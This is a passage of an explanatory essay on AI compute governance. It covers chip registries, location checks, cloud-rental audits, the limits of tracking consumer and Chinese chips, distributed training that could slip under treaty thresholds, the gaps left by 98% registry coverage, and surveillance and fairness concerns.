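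Inspectors would also have to see what the chips in monitored facilities are doing. One option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, which requires sending little data over the slow link, but it couldn't be used efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors could check this limit without reading anyone's code.

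### Why the task is smaller than tracing every chip

None of these aims requires tracing ordinary chips such as the microcontroller in a washing machine. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate the production of the advanced processors that AI training needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each controlled product in nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 worldwide. It suggests that a registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

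Those six would cover much of the supply but leave out AMD, Huawei and the neoclouds. Nvidia also often doesn't know who ends up with its chips.

Another reason for optimism about controlling AI compute is that developers doing ordinary commercial training put their chips in large data centres, where fast connections let thousands of chips work on one model. But nobody has an exact count of the chips elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that millions of relevant chips already exist, that no central body appears to have tracked them, and that public estimates are often very uncertain.

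Finding the data centres instead of tracking the chips would be hard. A data centre with 5,000 H100s uses about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity in 2023, and most data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI. A government could hide 5,000 H100s among ordinary computers, so the paper recommends tracking chips from the factory.

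### Chips outside the controlled supply

**Gaming graphics cards** can train AI models, and people have pooled large numbers of them to mine cryptocurrency. Their limited memory makes them awkward for large models. Matching the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in sixteen H100s would take 40 top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice large-scale pooling of consumer cards. If they didn't, governments would have to monitor equipment in people's homes, which would be a serious invasion of privacy.

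**Processors in cars and robots** are even less practical for training. They mostly run finished models, they are scattered, and their owners need them for other work. A carmaker with remote access to its fleet might pool some of the cars' computing power, but slow connections and limited memory would hinder training. These chips would matter more if the danger came from using a model rather than training it. Some small models already run on a laptop, and no chip registry could realistically cover every device able to run one.

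**Chinese-made AI chips** are a much larger gap. An Ascend 910B has about a third of an H100's 16-bit performance and a 910C about 60%, so the 805,000 Ascend processors that SemiAnalysis attributes to Huawei in 2025 would equal between 260,000 and 490,000 H100s, depending on the mix. American export enforcement can largely ignore these chips once they are in China, though not the TSMC dies inside some of them. An international agreement would have to account for all of them, and only China could supply reliable records of where they went.

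Chips sold before a rule takes effect have the same computing power as registered ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that older A100s are often the best choice for someone trying to avoid detection, because they are cheap, plentiful and have a lot of memory for their speed. Newer training methods can combine different kinds of chips, so a developer could add unregistered A100s to a registered cluster and exceed a limit without the regulator noticing.

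### Chips rented through the cloud

Registries, location checks and inspections don't reveal that a company in Shanghai is renting an H100 in Johor. BIS's November rule covers large rentals of this kind, but somebody still has to identify the customer and find out how much computing it has used.

For the second question, Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of cloud companies' records. The cloud company multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, by the share of that speed actually used, and by the time in seconds, then reports each customer's total to BIS or an auditor twice a year. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and uses 40% of their maximum speed:

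1,000 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations

If the customer instead rented 500 chips from each of two companies, each company would record only about 5 × 10²³. Each rental would also be below the 758-H100 limit in BIS's rule, unless a network linked the two sites into a single pool. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think cloud companies would need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They rate the audits as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive.

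Cloud companies can identify their customers more easily than they can see what those customers are computing. A shell company can still rent chips for someone else, so large rentals need the same ownership checks that exporters make before a sale.

### Training spread over many small sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, published in May 2026, tests how much a developer could do with chips at many small, unregistered sites. It assumes each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the limit in the draft treaty, and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second. The developer has up to two years, during which the authorities search for it using satellite images, electricity data and inspections.

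The sites use a method called DiLoCo. Each site (or small group of sites) trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and then they all exchange compressed updates and average them. This takes far less communication than normal training, but some of the computing is wasted. The paper represents the useful fraction as:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first factor is the loss from exchanging updates less often, and the second is the loss from compressing them. The third, η_rep, is usually the most important and ranges from 0.15 to 0.90. It reflects how copies trained on different data drift apart, which makes their average worse than a well-coordinated update. The last factor applies only when several sites share one copy of a model that is too big for any one of them.

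A further penalty, χ, applies because a small site can hold only a small model, and training a small model beyond a certain point is a poor use of computing power. In the paper's example for 10²⁵ operations, η is 0.37, so the sites have to perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to get the effect of 10²⁵. With χ at 0.625, the result is only as good as a well-proportioned model trained centrally with 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

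| Training compute reached | Hardware | Hardware cost | Equivalent compute for a well-proportioned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the draft treaty's ban | 32 H100s at 2 sites | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵, the EU threshold | 544 GH200s at 34 sites | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, as for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 31,250 A100s at 625 sites | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶, the California threshold | 75,296 H100s at 4,706 sites | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

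(The GH200 is a relative of the H100 with more memory.)

The first two rows are the most worrying for regulators because many companies could afford the hardware. The last row is less alarming than it looks, because after two years and $3.8 billion the developer would have a model trained with the equivalent of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Better algorithms would make the new model more capable than GPT-4, but these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that distributed training can match current frontier models.

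The estimates for large networks are also uncertain. The biggest published run using this kind of method, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The paper takes its main efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then extends them to thousands of sites. It also assumes the developer has enough good training data and can keep the project secret for up to two years, though it reports that even six months would be enough to pass the thresholds by a wide margin.

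The paper rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against governments, because distributed training needs extra chips and each one adds a chance of discovery. If many registered chips stopped replying to location checks, that would also be a warning. Monitoring internet traffic would probably achieve little, according to the paper, because each site needs less than 40 megabits per second and can disguise its pattern of use.

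It also recommends counting memory as well as speed when deciding which sites must register. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s, so they would fall below the draft treaty's limit, but they have more than three times as much memory and can hold a much larger model. Requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes of memory would force a developer to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of reaching 10²⁵ operations by about 50%.

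More sites also mean more employees who might talk. The paper supports rewards for whistleblowers and notes that the Senate has passed a bill offering such rewards for reports of chip smuggling. They would work immediately with existing chips but do little to influence people working for a foreign government.

### What 98% coverage would miss

A high percentage of registered chips can be misleading because the registry may still miss a large number. In a hypothetical world with 10 million AI chips, a registry that covered 98% of them would miss 200,000.

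Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, so the missing chips would be enough for 12 such clusters. Clusters have grown since then, and developers rarely publish exact figures. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites estimates that spending on frontier training runs grows 3.5 times a year and that chips deliver 1.37 times as much computing per dollar each year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of 4.8 times a year. If the computing power of the largest training clusters grew at that rate, the equivalent of Meta's cluster in mid-2026 would have the computing power of about 380,000 H100s. This extrapolation is at least physically plausible, since the 960-megawatt Amazon campus pictured in *Domestic frontier AI regulation* could power about 800,000 H100s.

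If the 200,000 missing chips were all H100s, they would amount to about half of a current frontier cluster by this estimate. They could still support two of the 75,296-chip networks in the paper's most expensive example, and someone could break the draft treaty's ban with 32 of the chips.

The comparison leaves out who has the chips. A government that had them all could build a cluster if it also had the buildings, electricity, networking equipment and engineers, but nobody could easily bring the chips together if 50,000 small businesses each had four. Some of the chips might also be broken or much slower than an H100. On the other hand, a developer can use fewer chips for longer, and the owner of a registered chip can still misuse it.

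The 98% is hard to establish because officials would need to know the total number of chips. They could compare the registry with production records, but those wouldn't show how many chips had been scrapped or include any made in a secret factory. To leave fewer than 16,384 of 10 million chips unregistered, the registry would have to cover more than 99.8%. Coverage of 98% would be a great improvement on what BIS has now for export controls, but far too low for the draft treaty without other ways to find the rest.

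### Finding existing chips and building the tools

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how governments could locate chips already in use. Each country would declare its data centres with AI chips, count the chips and enter them in a registry. Foreign inspectors would then look for a random sample of the registered chips. If chips might be moved between visits, they would be monitored continuously using cameras and guarded perimeters. Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared sites using informants, electricity data and hacking.

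The paper describes this as technically possible now but politically difficult, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors into sensitive buildings. It suggests making inspections easier by moving chips into fewer data centres, perhaps with tax incentives for small owners, who could still own their chips and use them remotely. It also advises against putting AI data centres on military bases, where inspections would be harder to negotiate. The draft treaty adds sales records, compulsory reporting and short-notice inspections.

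Ansari's April 2026 review of 20 ways to govern AI hardware rates both chip registries and software-based location checks "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Location checks built into tamper-resistant hardware still require research, while physical inspections and trade-data analysis are possible today. The ratings come from one person's reading of published work, not from tests.

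An international agreement would ideally combine a registry with tools that show what a chip has been computing, but the registry could be ready much sooner. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop reliable counters inside chips, then another 4 years before enough chips have them. By then, advanced chipmaking may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the counters everywhere. Ansari estimates that the opportunity to require them widely will end between about 2032 and 2036. Until enough chips have counters, inspectors would have to check chips' use in person.

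### Concentrated power and surveillance

Governments that know where all the AI chips are could use that knowledge for other purposes. Ansari cites warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse chip registries, and that established AI companies could use controls on computing to keep out competitors. Monitoring workloads would also reveal a lot about a company's research. Countries with few chips of their own would have little say in the rules.

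Supporters reply that a registry can be limited to a few large companies and needn't contain anything about ordinary people. This is convincing for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold may fall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. A government worried about a fixed level of capability would have to monitor owners of fewer and fewer chips. The draft treaty's 16-chip limit would already affect some university laboratories.

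Governments can reduce the intrusion by collecting less. A camera pointed at a rack reveals less than repeating a company's calculations to check them, and a signal delay gives only a chip's approximate location. Governments could also share control, for example by requiring several of them to approve before anyone disables a chip, though Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such a system in detail. A country could also accept a registry but refuse to allow chips to be disabled, since a registry doesn't require that power.

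An agreement that lets only approved countries buy advanced chips would face the same complaint of unfairness as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* replies that American export controls already exclude some countries, and that an agreement would at least give them a way to regain access. This argument applies better to China than to the United Arab Emirates, which can already import advanced chips and would be accepting a new condition.

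*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse and could leak sensitive information, but argues that racing to build superintelligence is more dangerous, possibly fatal to humanity. Someone who thinks that danger is remote has little reason to accept inspectors wherever there are more than 16 chips, but might still accept a registry that helps catch smugglers.
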